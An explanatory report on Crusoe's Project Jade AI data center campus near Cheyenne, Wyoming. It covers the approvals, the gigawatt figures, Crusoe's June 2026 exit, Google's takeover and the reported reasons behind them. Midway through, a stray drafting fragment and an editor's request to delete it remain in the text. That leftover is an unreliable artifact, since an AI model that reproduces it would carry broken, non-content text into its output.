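# Crusoe's exit from its Wyoming data center project in 2026

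## What was Crusoe planning to build in Wyoming?

Crusoe is a Denver company that builds AI data centers and rents out its own computing power. In July 2025, Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass announced a very large AI data center campus outside Cheyenne, Wyoming. The campus was called Project Jade under Crusoe. In June 2026, Crusoe said it had paused its work there at its customer's request. The project continued as Project Tembo with Google as the developer, and Google acquired Crusoe's site in November 2026.

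### A campus, its power and its owners

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. AI companies need large numbers of these computers to train their models and answer users' requests, so developers now put several data centers on a campus, a single site with shared roads and power lines.

The industry measures a data center campus by its electrical load, since the power available limits how many chips the site can run. The load is the most power the site can draw at any one moment, and it is given in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The energy the site uses over a year also depends on how hard the computers work. Crusoe's first target for Cheyenne was 1.8 GW. A campus of that size would use about 15.8 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full load, and somewhat less in practice.

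Value the Markets' *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center*, a copy of an Associated Press story from the days after the announcement, says a gigawatt can power up to a million homes, which is more homes than Wyoming has people. TechRadar's *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, compares 1.8 GW to Denver's power needs.

Several companies usually share the work on a data center project. A developer finds the site, gets the permits and the power, and puts up the buildings. A tenant leases them and in most cases fills them with its own computers. In news reports, "the customer" means the tenant. If the site has its own power plant, someone has to own the plant and sell its electricity. The project also involves the utility, the regulated company that supplies electricity to homes and businesses in the area. One company can hold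 two of these roles, as Google now does in Cheyenne, where it is developing a campus for its own use.

Much of the confusion about Crusoe's exit comes from treating Project Jade as one project with one owner. Jean (2026) reports in *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*, an article for the Wyoming news site Cowboy State Daily, that Tallgrass officials said it had always been three projects: the power plant, which was Tallgrass's; the buildings, which were Crusoe's; and the computing inside the buildings, which belonged to a customer they did not name. Tallgrass had an interest in describing it this way, because in June 2026 it wanted to show that losing Crusoe changed very little. But the county's paperwork from before the split supports the officials' description, with separate site plans for the data center and the power plant.

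### The companies

Before it turned to AI, Crusoe set out to run computers on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise burn. The company began with this idea in 2018 as Crusoe Energy Systems, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*, a profile in a directory of data centers. Oil wells often bring up natural gas along with the oil, and where there is no pipeline nearby to take it away, operators burn it at the well, a practice called flaring. Crusoe's idea was to put computers at the well and power them with that gas. An early use was Bitcoin mining, which suits remote wells because a mining computer earns money by doing calculations, and it can do them anywhere with cheap power and an internet connection.

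In 2022 Crusoe raised money for a cloud service, which rents computing to other companies over the internet, and bought a manufacturer, Easter-Owens Electric, to make its own modular data center equipment. By the time of the Wyoming announcement, it was building a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, for the software company Oracle, whose customer there is OpenAI. Throughout, Crusoe largely kept to its approach of putting computers next to cheap, underused energy.

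Tallgrass was to supply the energy. It runs more than 10,000 miles of pipelines and related assets in 14 states and is backed by the investment firm Blackstone. It has worked in Wyoming for over a decade and has more than 200 employees there. Tallgrass put its investment in the power plant at $7 billion, a big step up even for a company of its size, which had spent nearly $1 billion across Wyoming over the previous three years.

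The third company is Black Hills Corp., whose subsidiary Black Hills Energy is the electric utility in Cheyenne. It had no part in the July 2025 announcement, and it appears in the early publicity mostly as the company whose other customers the project would not affect.

### The announcement of July 2025

Crusoe and Tallgrass announced their plan for a data center campus in a joint release on 24 July 2025 (Tallgrass, 2025). The campus would start at 1.8 GW and was designed "to scale up to 10 gigawatts". It would run on natural gas, with renewable energy from the region added later. Tallgrass would contribute its existing gas and water infrastructure in Wyoming. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive and co-founder, called the campus an "American AI factory", and the state's governor and both its senators praised it in the release.

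The companies did not name a tenant or give a cost or opening date in the release. Its subheading includes the campus in Crusoe's "20+ gigawatt pipeline of projects", and a developer's pipeline normally includes sites still under negotiation or development as well as those with a signed contract.

A gas plant can capture carbon dioxide from its exhaust and send it away for permanent burial, and Tallgrass already had a carbon storage hub in the region. The release also set no date or amount for carbon capture. It stated only that being close to the hub "will also provide long-term carbon capture solutions". By January 2026 the companies were presenting capture as something they could do if it proved worthwhile, and in November 2026 Crusoe wrote in retrospect of a "long-term roadmap" for it.

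Cost is one likely reason for the vagueness. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, told Jean that power from a data center's own plant costs well over $100 per megawatt-hour, and that capturing the carbon would probably raise this to around $150. Every extra $10 per megawatt-hour adds about $158 million a year for a 1.8 GW campus running at full load.

Microsoft has had data centers in Cheyenne since 2012, and Meta was close to finishing an $800 million one. The cool climate makes it easier to keep computers from overheating, and electricity has been cheap. But nothing there had been on this scale, and the mayor, Patrick Collins, told the Associated Press that the project was "a game changer".

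### The county's approval

The site is about eight miles south of Cheyenne along US 85, on former ranch land. Laramie County had to rezone the land before anyone could lawfully build a data center there. The rezoning application was filed in July 2025, the month of the announcement. Laramie County (2025) scheduled a public hearing before its planning commission for 11 September, on rezoning parts of three sections of land as a planned unit development, a type of zoning that a county writes for one large project.

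In October the county commissioners, who have the final word, unanimously approved the change. WyoFile, a nonprofit news organization, described the resulting Switchgrass Industrial Park as a 1,375-acre site (a little over two square miles) with room for a major data center and a 1.8 GW power plant.

Besides zoning approval for the land's use, the project needed approval of two site plans for its layout. One was for Project Jade, the data center, and the other was for Tallgrass's neighboring power site, then called BFC Power and Cheyenne Power Hub. Laramie County (2026) listed both under one item for the commissioners' meeting of 6 January 2026 and noted that each required its own motion. The commissioners approved the project unanimously, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Laramie County commission unanimously approves massive AI data center* (2026), completing the local approvals in about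 six months.

At the hearing, neighbors asked the commissioners to reconsider. Power Magazine's *Wyoming Approves Data Center Campus That Includes 2.7 GW* mentions worries about contaminated water and the loss of open views. Drew Perkins, the governor's chief of staff, supported the campus as part of a national contest with China over AI. Gunnar Malm, the commission's chair, likened the campus to the county's role in nuclear deterrence (Cheyenne has an important nuclear weapons base).

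Matt Field, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, described the project's approach to power supply as "BYOP", for "bring your own power", and said it would keep the project from affecting local electricity rates. Jean (2026), in *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts*, put this to Cale Case, a Republican state senator, who was unconvinced. Case asked whether the data center would buy from Black Hills when the plant broke down, and whether anything would protect the utility's other customers. Perkins also expected the data center's developers to want a grid connection eventually, and told the commissioners that Wyoming's rules would make Crusoe and Tallgrass pay for it.

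I think is not needed here: the companies' own later account settles part of the point.

*(Drafting slip: please delete the one-sentence paragraph directly above. The section continues here.)*

Case had a point. When Crusoe described the project in November 2026, it listed grid power alongside the fuel cells and gas turbines, so the plan was not quite as self-sufficient as the slogan implied.

### What the commissioners approved

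New Project Media's *Crusoe, Tallgrass receive Laramie County, WY approvals* describes the plans in the county filings. Crusoe planned to build five data center buildings on 600 acres, with two support buildings, backup generators and batteries. Jean puts the size of the buildings at up to 800,000 square feet, about 14 American football fields. Tallgrass would build its plant on another 659 acres. Crusoe planned to start with drainage, a loop road and utility lines in early 2026, then add the buildings one after another. It aimed to have the site operating by the end of 2027. Google's later plan is smaller, with four buildings.

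Reports of the cost differ. New Project Media puts it at more than $40 billion for the data center and over $7 billion for the power plant, or about $50 billion in total, while Power Magazine and Jean both give more than $50 billion for the data center alone. Sums this large probably include the computers, which a tenant would usually buy.

Accounts of the water supply also differ. New Project Media reported that about 2 million gallons would come from the local water board, but Raymon Williams, Tallgrass's project director, told the commissioners that the companies would drill deep wells and not use public supplies. Crusoe planned to cool the chips with a closed loop, which recirculates the same water. Field said the first fill would take as much water as 20 households use, and the yearly top-up less than three households' worth. Those figures exclude the power plant's cooling water, which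 was to come from its own wells.

After the vote, the developers still had to answer comments from agencies, record easements (rights to run roads or lines across the land) and obtain the remaining regulatory approvals before they could start construction.

### 1.8 or 2.7 gigawatts?

Crusoe planned a data center with a load of 1.8 GW. Some sources call it a 2.7 GW data center, but that figure is the maximum output of the power plant Tallgrass planned next door.

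The mix-up began at the January hearing, where Williams spoke of turbines and fuel cells that would supply up to 2.7 GW to the data center. Jean took this to mean that the data center itself had grown by half since the summer. This led to the claim that the campus would use nearly three times as much power as all of Wyoming. New Project Media also writes of the campus's "2.7 GW demand", but later in the same article it gives the figure as the amount the plant can provide.

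Other sources distinguish the data center's capacity from the power plant's. Power Magazine gives 2.7 GW as the capacity of the gas-fired plant. Global Energy Monitor's *BFC Power and Cheyenne Power Hub Unit 2*, an entry in a database of energy projects, lists one half of the plant at 1,350 MW, and Global Energy Monitor lists the other half at the same capacity, for a total of 2.7 GW. Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center*, published a week after the vote, put the data center at 1.8 GW, as did Bloomberg in June. The increase between October and January was in the capacity of the power plant, which WyoFile had earlier put at 1.8 GW.

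It makes sense for the plant to be larger than the load, because a site that relies mainly on its own generators has to keep running when some of them break down or need maintenance. Gas turbines also produce less power in thin air, and Cheyenne is more than 6,000 feet above sea level, so a plant there delivers less than its rated capacity.

The 10 GW in the original announcement was a long-term ambition, more than five times the load Crusoe first proposed. The January 2026 site plans did not cover it. Expanding to that scale would require more power plants and a new round of approvals.

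## What did Crusoe announce in June 2026, and was the project really paused?

On 9 June 2026, Crusoe told Bloomberg that it had paused its own work at Cheyenne at its customer's request. The project as a whole continued. By the next day, Black Hills and Tallgrass had said they were still working on the campus and that Crusoe was no longer part of it. The data center buildings could be called paused, because they had lost their developer and no replacement had been publicly named.

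### Four days in June

The earliest trace is in the permit files. DPR Construction, the builder, held the data center's stormwater permit, which is required for clearing land on this scale and sets rules for keeping mud and polluted runoff on the site. The permit ended on Monday 8 June. The termination was one sentence long and came with no replacement permit, according to measuredai, a newsletter on data center infrastructure that pieced together much of the project's history from public records.

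On Tuesday 9 June, Crusoe (2026) announced in a press release that it had signed contracts for 4.9 GW of capacity, including both the data centers it was building for other companies and its own cloud service. The data centers were on five campuses, four in Texas and one in Missouri. Crusoe did not mention Wyoming in the release.

The same day, Crusoe said of the Wyoming project in a statement to Bloomberg, "At the request of our customer, Crusoe has paused its development activities" (Bass, 2026, *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site*). Crusoe would not name the tenant, but it also declined to name the tenants of three campuses it did have under contract.

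Crusoe said only that it had paused "its" activities and gave no information about anyone else's. But Bloomberg's headline was about a paused site, and Crusoe had been the public face of the campus for almost a year, so many readers probably concluded that the whole project was on hold.

Black Hills responded in less than a day, before the New York stock market opened on Wednesday 10 June. Black Hills Corp. (2026) wrote that Crusoe was "no longer the development partner" and that the utility was working directly with the potential customer. The utility expected to begin supplying electricity in early 2028. Its chief executive, Linn Evans, said the project "has not been paused".

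Tallgrass officials made the same point that morning to Jean, the Cowboy State Daily reporter, on condition that she not name them. They said work had never stopped, the client had not changed, and Crusoe had left about two months earlier. They also said they had learned of Crusoe's statement from Bloomberg's article. The two companies had announced the campus together the previous summer, but they were evidently no longer coordinating their public statements. Crusoe did not answer Jean's questions.

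On Thursday 11 June, Bloomberg published a very different account of the "pause" in *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with the situation said Crusoe was under pressure to leave after failing to secure customers, including Google, which had raised concerns about the project's costs and timetable. Two of them said Google was now working on a deal with the remaining partners to buy computing from the site. Google and Blackstone declined to comment.

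### What Crusoe said and what Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg reported that Crusoe had failed to win customers two days after Crusoe's statement, and Crusoe itself never said so. TechRadar combined the two accounts in its headline of 12 June, writing that Crusoe "claimed it 'paused'" its plan after failing to win customers including Google. A reader could easily think Crusoe had announced both things. TechRadar also attributed some of the inside information to "a Crusoe employee", but Bloomberg had described its source only as a person familiar with Crusoe's business, who might be an investor or an adviser.

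The 4.9 GW was a running total of all Crusoe's contracts, most of which it had signed to build data centers for others. Jean also gets this wrong in her article, describing the figure as new infrastructure for Crusoe's cloud service, on top of its other projects. Crusoe did not add five gigawatts that week to replace Wyoming.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources were right about the outcome. They expected other companies to buy out Crusoe's interest, and Google did so in November. They said Google was negotiating with the remaining partners, and on 30 June Google filed a plan for the site in its own name. Their account of the reasons for the split is much harder to check. Jean wrote on the same day that nobody was explaining publicly why Crusoe had left.

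The companies' own statements can't be taken entirely at face value either. Jean reports that Crusoe was working on a funding round of more than $10 billion ahead of an expected stock market listing, which gave it a good reason to prefer "paused" to "replaced". Tallgrass officials, who had their own reasons to play down the loss, told Jean anonymously that only the sign on the buildings would change.

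Black Hills's statement about Crusoe deserves more weight, although the company also had an interest in calming people down. US securities law penalizes listed companies like Black Hills for misleading investors. The release ends with a standard legal notice that gives some protection to forecasts, such as the early 2028 date, but expressly excludes statements of historical fact. The statement that Crusoe was no longer the development partner is one of fact, so Black Hills would have been taking a real risk if it had got this wrong.

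### Who was "our customer"?

Two days after Crusoe's statement, a spokesperson told Torrence and colleagues that the company had no signed agreement with a potential customer in Wyoming, but had entered into exclusive talks. Most people would take "our customer" to mean a company that has signed a contract. In exclusive talks, one or both sides promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a time. This is a serious stage, but it does not oblige anyone to lease a data center.

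Crusoe and Bloomberg's sources agree on the central fact that there was no signed customer, but they describe the end of the talks differently. Crusoe says a customer asked it to pause, while the sources say a customer it had failed to secure wanted Crusoe gone. Both accounts could easily describe the same conversation.

Because the campus had no signed contract, it was never part of Crusoe's 4.9 GW of contracted capacity, so the company could stop work in Wyoming without lowering that figure. The campus may have been in Crusoe's pipeline of more than 40 GW, but the company did not publish a list of the projects in it.

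Black Hills Corp. also used the word "customer" loosely. In one short release, it called the same company "the hyperscaler customer", "the potential large-load customer" and "the prospective customer". (A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run computing at the largest scale, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon.) For a utility, though, the customer is whoever buys the electricity, and this company had signed a substation agreement with Black Hills. In April it had also signed an agreement to reserve generating equipment, for which it had already advanced more than $200 million in refundable payments.

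measuredai identifies this company as Google, based on the utility's later filings. If that is right, Google had backed the campus's power supply with a large sum by June but had not signed a lease with its developer. The main power contracts were also unsigned, so "potential" was a fair description of both relationships.

None of the three companies named Google in its June statements. Crusoe has not explicitly said that Google was the customer that asked it to pause, but it very likely was, because Tallgrass said the client had not changed when Crusoe left, and Google emerged as the client over the summer.

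### When did Crusoe leave?

The sources give dates for Crusoe's exit from early 2026 to November, partly because a developer can leave a project in several ways. Crusoe seems to have stopped construction, lost its place in the negotiations, and given up its legal rights to the site at different times.

Tallgrass's account puts the exit earliest. Two months before 10 June would be around 10 April, but Jean also writes that Crusoe left "early this year" and "months ago". January or February seems too early, because Crusoe was still presenting the project to the county commissioners on 6 January, and its spokesperson later said it had done some site preparation, which it had planned to begin in early 2026. April is the more specific date and leaves time for that work. Kearl also writes in *Jade Without the Builder* that Crusoe left months before any announcement, but he got this from Tallgrass,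 so it is not independent confirmation.

The equipment agreement of 22 April is weak evidence that Crusoe had already left the project. Black Hills signed it with the prospective customer and not with Crusoe, less than two weeks after the departure date that Tallgrass's account implies, but the utility seems to have dealt directly with the customer all along. In Black Hills Corp.'s *Q2 2026 Black Hills Corporation Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 6 August, a Scotiabank analyst asked about the "confusion" in June, and Evans replied that the company had negotiated with the hyperscaler from "essentially day one".

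The county's dealings with Google are better evidence. On 14 May the Laramie County planning director told a public hearing, "we met with Google last week". The director said this almost a month before Crusoe's statement and had no obvious stake in how the exit looked. In a letter the week after the hearing, the county disclosed that its confidentiality agreement was with Crusoe only. Google's name in effect became public at the hearing, but the press did not report Crusoe's exit until June.

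A meeting with the county doesn't prove that Crusoe had left, since a future tenant might also want to meet local officials before committing to a project this large. But the plan Google filed on 30 June makes a takeover by May look more likely. It lists Google as the developer and owner and reduces the number of buildings from five to four. Google had probably started redesigning the campus of about three million square feet before Crusoe's statement, because doing it in the three weeks afterward would have been very quick.

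However, a person familiar with Crusoe's business told Torrence and colleagues that Crusoe had been in touch with a prospective customer "as recently as Monday", 8 June, the day the stormwater permit ended. The person said Crusoe was still in talks to remain involved, but conceded that a buyout was more likely. Crusoe also had some bargaining power because one of its subsidiaries owned the local approvals for the data center.

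The end of the permit is consistent with either account. A construction stormwater permit normally stays in force until the builder has stabilized the ground or someone else has taken responsibility for it, which can be well after work stops. The permit's end therefore shows that Crusoe's builder was formally finished by 8 June, but not when the digging stopped.

Most plausibly, Tallgrass and the customer began working without Crusoe in April or early May, while Crusoe still held its approvals and was trying to stay in the project until at least 8 June. Tallgrass would then date the exit from the day it stopped working with Crusoe, while someone close to Crusoe would see the negotiation as still open. The county commissioners told residents on 8 July that Crusoe "has withdrawn from the project". Crusoe's remaining interest in the site passed to Google in November.

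### What stopped and what carried on

There is good evidence that work on the power supply continued. According to measuredai, construction of a 7.2-mile gas pipeline to the site began on 2 March, and crews were still laying pipe in July. Mitsubishi announced the plant's two main turbines on 15 May, by which time Crusoe had already left, according to Tallgrass. Construction of the substation that will connect the campus to the grid began on 10 June, the same day Black Hills denied there was a pause.

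Tallgrass's claim that work never stopped is overstated for the data center itself. Crusoe's spokesperson said the company had stopped work at the site, and its builder no longer had a stormwater permit. The earthmoving that Tallgrass officials described to Jean was to prepare for the power plant. Google then needed to submit a revised plan for the buildings to the county. Design work may well have continued throughout, but physical work on this part of the campus had probably stopped.

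This may not have delayed the project much. Tallgrass officials said the power plant would take longest to build, so the data center could wait a while without holding up the rest. In August, Evans told investors that Black Hills Corp. had seen no delay from Crusoe's exit, but he was talking mainly about the utility's negotiations, which he still hoped to finish by the end of September.

Black Hills also said the project was progressing "as planned". The project had not stopped, but its planned start of service had moved back by about a year. In February the company's managers had spoken of the first quarter of 2027, and by June the date was early 2028. The public statements do not establish whether the trouble with Crusoe contributed to the delay.

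Most of the companies' June statements can therefore be true at once. Crusoe had stopped its work, possibly at the request of a customer that had not signed a lease. Black Hills was still negotiating, and Tallgrass was still preparing to build its plant. Bloomberg's claim that Crusoe was being pushed out also fits, since a customer that wants a different developer would naturally start by asking the current one to stop.

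Crusoe never resumed the project, despite the suggestion that it might. Resuming was perhaps still possible on 8 June, if Crusoe's talks were as open as the person familiar with its business said. When Google bought the site in November, Crusoe described the sale as "the completion" of its "pre-development work" in Wyoming.

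## Why did Google and Oracle not sign with Crusoe?

Unnamed people told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Google had concerns about the cost and timetable of the Cheyenne campus, and that Oracle doubted the power plan and was reluctant to take on a second site with Crusoe. Crusoe's troubles at its campus in Abilene, Texas, make both accounts believable, but Google has kept Crusoe as the developer of another Texas campus, so it can't have lost all confidence in the company. Google more likely found that it could have the Wyoming campus without Crusoe and saw little reason to accept terms it disliked.

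### The reported reasons

Almost all the public evidence comes from a Bloomberg report of 11 June by Torrence and colleagues, which gives no figures for the cost or the timetable. It is therefore unclear how overpriced Google may have thought the campus was, or how long a delay it may have feared.

Crusoe tried Oracle first, but their talks about Wyoming failed. Oracle was already leasing the Abilene campus, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, so it knew Crusoe's work better than any other large customer did. According to Bloomberg's sources, Oracle was skeptical of the Wyoming site's power plan and reluctant to work with Crusoe on data centers beyond Abilene. The second objection is more damaging because it is a judgment about Crusoe itself, while a developer can improve a power plan.

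Oracle probably refused no later than the summer of 2025, though the article gives no date. Crusoe approached Oracle before it discussed the campus with Google, and by August 2025 Crusoe was telling investors that Google was considering a deal in Wyoming. If that order is right, Oracle had doubts months before the best-known problem at Abilene, a cooling failure in early 2026. The failure may have worried Google, but it can't explain why Oracle hesitated.

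Oracle would also have looked at an early version of the power plan, from before the companies publicly discussed fuel cells. Google was eventually satisfied with the supply. In October 2026 it signed agreements with Black Hills that run through 2048, according to Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026).

A person familiar with Crusoe's business, also unnamed, told Bloomberg that the company had presented a budget within the prospective customer's range. That budget could still have been higher than what the customer would pay to do the work itself, and Bloomberg printed no answer to the complaint about the timetable.

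Oracle replied by email that "Crusoe remains a strong and reliable partner" and that it regularly assesses new sites with Crusoe and others. In the parts of the email Bloomberg quoted, Oracle did not deny turning down the Wyoming project. Oracle had good reason to be polite, because much of the computing it sells to OpenAI runs in Crusoe's buildings.

Anyone with first-hand knowledge of these talks probably worked for one of the companies or advised one, so none of the sources is likely to be neutral. Even sources who correctly expected Crusoe to lose the project could have been wrong about what mattered most to Google.

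### How Crusoe built Abilene

Abilene was Crusoe's first very large data center campus. Its developers first planned to mine cryptocurrency there but changed the design after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, according to the Associated Press story *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). The energy company Lancium provides the site, Crusoe develops the buildings, and Oracle leases them and fills them with servers for OpenAI.

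Crusoe started building the first two buildings in June 2024 and another six in March 2025. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe on the financing, wrote that the company expected the first two to have power in the first half of 2025 and the rest by mid-2026. On 30 September 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud. The first phase may still have been on time, since a building can have power for months before its computers are in service.

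The other six buildings do seem to have fallen behind schedule. O'Brien gave their completion date as the end of 2026, and Bass reported that they were still under construction in June 2026. A delay of around six months would not be unusual for a project this size, and Oracle insisted in March that Abilene was on schedule. But Google was negotiating over Wyoming during the same months, and Abilene was the obvious place to check how well Crusoe met its deadlines.

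### The cooling failure and the gas generators

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the incident, reported in March that winter weather affected some of Abilene's liquid cooling machinery in early 2026 and that data center buildings went offline for days (republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). Densely packed AI chips give off more heat than fans can easily remove, so pumps circulate liquid past them to carry the heat away. If the liquid stops flowing, the operator has to shut the computers down quickly or risk damaging them.

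Crusoe had finished only two of the eight buildings by late March. If more than one building went down, as Bloomberg's wording implies, the failure probably stopped most or all of the working campus. Days without service are serious for a customer that has filled the buildings with expensive chips. Bloomberg's sources said reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, but did not say which equipment failed or whether the fault was in its design, installation or operation.

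A company considering Cheyenne would naturally have asked about this, because winters there are much colder than in Abilene. But Microsoft has run data centers in Cheyenne for years, so engineers already know how to handle the climate.

According to Torrence and colleagues, Crusoe also had trouble running gas generators at Abilene, and VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site gas power, came in to help. They don't say when this happened or how much of the power supply it affected. Oracle has described the 350-megawatt gas plant next to its buildings as a backup, with most of the electricity coming from the grid. In Cheyenne, gas was to be a main source of power from the start, so a similar problem there could have been much worse.

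But Tallgrass was responsible for the gas plant in Cheyenne. Crusoe's trouble with generators may help explain why Oracle distrusted a gas-powered site, if it came early enough. It is a poor explanation for why Google replaced Crusoe, since Google kept Tallgrass and its turbines.

### The expansion that Oracle and OpenAI dropped

From mid-2025, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan. Its sources blamed long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of how much computing it would need. Sachin Katti, an infrastructure executive at OpenAI, wrote that the company had considered expanding the site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

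*The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene* (Gardizy, 2026), an article in the technology publication The Information, gives a slightly different sequence. OpenAI declined the extra space several weeks before the news came out. Oracle still planned to take it for another AI customer, but later dropped that plan too. This makes it harder to attribute the whole decision to OpenAI, because Oracle had a separate chance to expand with Crusoe and did not take it.

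Oracle may have been short of money. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* puts Oracle's debt at more than $100 billion and says the company was spending more cash than it brought in. Power for the new buildings was also about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips. Tom's Hardware considers this a good reason for OpenAI to walk away, since it would otherwise be paying for outdated hardware. This is not entirely convincing, because a tenant can usually wait and fill a new building with current chips. Still, a year's wait for power is a drawback if other sites can have it sooner.

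On 9 March, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep". Tom's Hardware pointed out that Oracle was defending the existing campus and its wider agreement to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI, which nobody had reported as canceled. Oracle did not say whether it had dropped the expansion.

Other companies were interested in the space almost immediately. According to Bloomberg's sources, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as a tenant, because Nvidia wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than those of its rival AMD. Microsoft took the site instead. On 27 March, three weeks after Bloomberg's first report, Crusoe announced that it would build two data center buildings for Microsoft and a 900-megawatt power plant beside them. Crusoe had broken ground by June.

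The lost expansion was a setback for Crusoe, as Torrence and colleagues say, but it is fairly weak evidence that customers distrusted the company. The talks could have ended over money, forecasts or the wait for power, without any complaint about Crusoe's work. Microsoft also signed within a few months of the cooling failure, for a project with a larger gas plant than the one already at Abilene. It presumably looked into both problems before signing.

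### Google kept Crusoe in Armstrong County

The best evidence against a general loss of confidence in Crusoe is its partnership with Google on a data center campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Crusoe applied for local tax relief for the campus, called Goodnight, in August 2024 and began construction in May 2025, according to *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*, a profile by the energy project tracker Cleanview. In November 2025 Google announced a $40 billion investment in Texas, and The Texas Tribune reported that this included a data center in Armstrong County. Google later confirmed the partnership to Cleanview.

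Around the time of the Texas announcement, New Project Media reported in *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* that Crusoe had agreed to sell the project to Google. Trinetti (2026), in *Google’s Goodnight Data Centers*, writes that Google took control of the main site through a synthetic lease led by Bank of America, in which lenders pay for a property and own it on paper, while the company using it has most of an owner's control and risk. The campus is to have six buildings with about 1 GW of capacity for computers, and construction had cost $3.6 billion by September 2026.

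Crusoe stayed on as the developer of Google's campus in Armstrong County after Google took over. It said in November 2026, in the statement announcing the sale of its Wyoming site, that it was developing the campus. Google therefore kept Crusoe on one large campus within a few months of doing without it on another. Google is unlikely to have left Crusoe in charge of a project costing billions if it had decided that the company could not be trusted to build a data center.

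This evidence is limited. Cleanview's satellite images from February 2026 showed two buildings up and four more under construction. Replacing a developer at that stage means handing over contracts, crews and half-finished work, which could easily delay a project by a year. In Wyoming, Crusoe had done little more than prepare the ground. Google could have had the same moderate doubts about Crusoe in both places and acted on them only in Wyoming, where changing developers was easier.

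Google was also more cautious about Crusoe's power supply than about its buildings. Crusoe has proposed a 933-megawatt gas plant at Armstrong County, and the last two buildings are designed to run on that plant alone. Google told Cleanview it had not signed an offtake agreement, a long-term contract to buy the plant's output. A person familiar with the partnership said the two companies were still negotiating how much power Google would take. Google's caution might reflect doubts about Crusoe as a power producer, but the plant also had unresolved permitting and water problems, which would give any buyer reason to wait.

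In July 2026, a month after the split in Wyoming, Crusoe filed plans for an expansion at Armstrong County worth about $1 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026). The filings name no tenant. They extend the campus to at least six buildings, and the February images already showed work on six. The filings may only be the paperwork for buildings that Crusoe had started months earlier, rather than a sign of new confidence in the company.

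In the other announcement, on 15 July, Crusoe (2026) and Lancium said they would build a new 1 GW data center campus in Childress, Texas, for an unnamed "leading hyperscale technology company". This customer may also have committed before June, since Crusoe's contracts at that point already included a Texas campus that it had not identified. Even so, the customer went ahead after Bloomberg published the complaints about Abilene. Lancium will own the land and develop the energy infrastructure at Childress, so Crusoe will be responsible only for the data center.

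### Did Google still need Crusoe?

Doubts about Crusoe's work therefore explain some of what happened, but not why Google treated the two campuses so differently. Money is another possible reason. A developer expects a profit for taking on a project's early risk, and the customer pays that profit through the rent or the purchase price. Futuriom's *Cloud Company or Construction Kingpin?* (2025), drawing on reporting by The Information, describes Crusoe's strategy as borrowing to build a data center and then selling it to pay for the next. Crusoe expected to spend about $30 billion through 2030 and to raise $18 billion of that by selling stakes in its developments, so it could hardly afford to build without a profit.

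Crusoe would probably also have paid more than Google to borrow. Each extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year. A signed lease from Google would have narrowed the gap, though not necessarily closed it, because lenders consider the tenant's credit. The cost of a middleman fits well with the report that Google was worried about costs. It is also consistent with the claim that Crusoe's budget was within range, since Google could have found the price acceptable and still preferred to save the developer's margin.

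An idea that one person described to Bloomberg counts against this explanation. Under it, a neocloud backed by Google would lease capacity at the Wyoming campus. A neocloud is a newer company that rents out AI computing, often with much weaker credit than Google's. The arrangement would have put a second company between Google and the buildings and presumably added another profit margin. Its attraction was that it would have kept the spending off Google's balance sheet, so at some point at least some of those involved cared more about that than about cutting out intermediaries.

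Bloomberg's reporting complicates the theory that Google always meant to own the campus. Google did end up as the owner in Wyoming, and it took control in Armstrong County too. But as late as 11 June, Bloomberg's sources expected Google to buy computing from the Wyoming site, which doesn't require owning it. Google filed its plan as the owner less than three weeks later. The sources may have been out of date or used their terms loosely, or Google may have settled on ownership fairly late.

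A preference for ownership can explain why Google did not lease the Wyoming data center from Crusoe, but not why it did without Crusoe as the builder. In Armstrong County, Google took control and Crusoe carried on as the developer. The reported worries about cost and timetable could explain why Crusoe did not stay on as the developer in Wyoming.

Black Hills, the utility, made it easier for Google to act on those worries by insisting from the start on negotiating directly with the end user. A utility may have to order equipment years before a campus opens, so it wants a promise to pay from the company that will use the power and can best afford it. On the August earnings call, Marne Jones, the utility's head of operations, listed managing financial risk and protecting existing customers among the principles behind the talks, according to the transcript from Black Hills Corp.

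Black Hills' approach meant that Crusoe did not control the campus's most valuable asset, its access to power, though nothing suggests that the utility wanted Crusoe to leave. In many projects, a developer secures the power first and then sells access to it, so a customer that drops the developer loses its place in line for power. But Google already had its own relationship with Black Hills, and Tallgrass was building the gas plant. Crusoe held valuable local approvals, but Google could buy them.

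The main difference between the two campuses is probably how much Crusoe had contributed. In Armstrong County, it had assembled the land and started the buildings, and was planning much of the power supply, before Google announced its involvement. In Wyoming, others were providing the power and there were no buildings yet. Even a moderate worry about the price or the opening date could have been enough for Google to replace Crusoe there, and the failures at Abilene would have made such a worry easy to justify.

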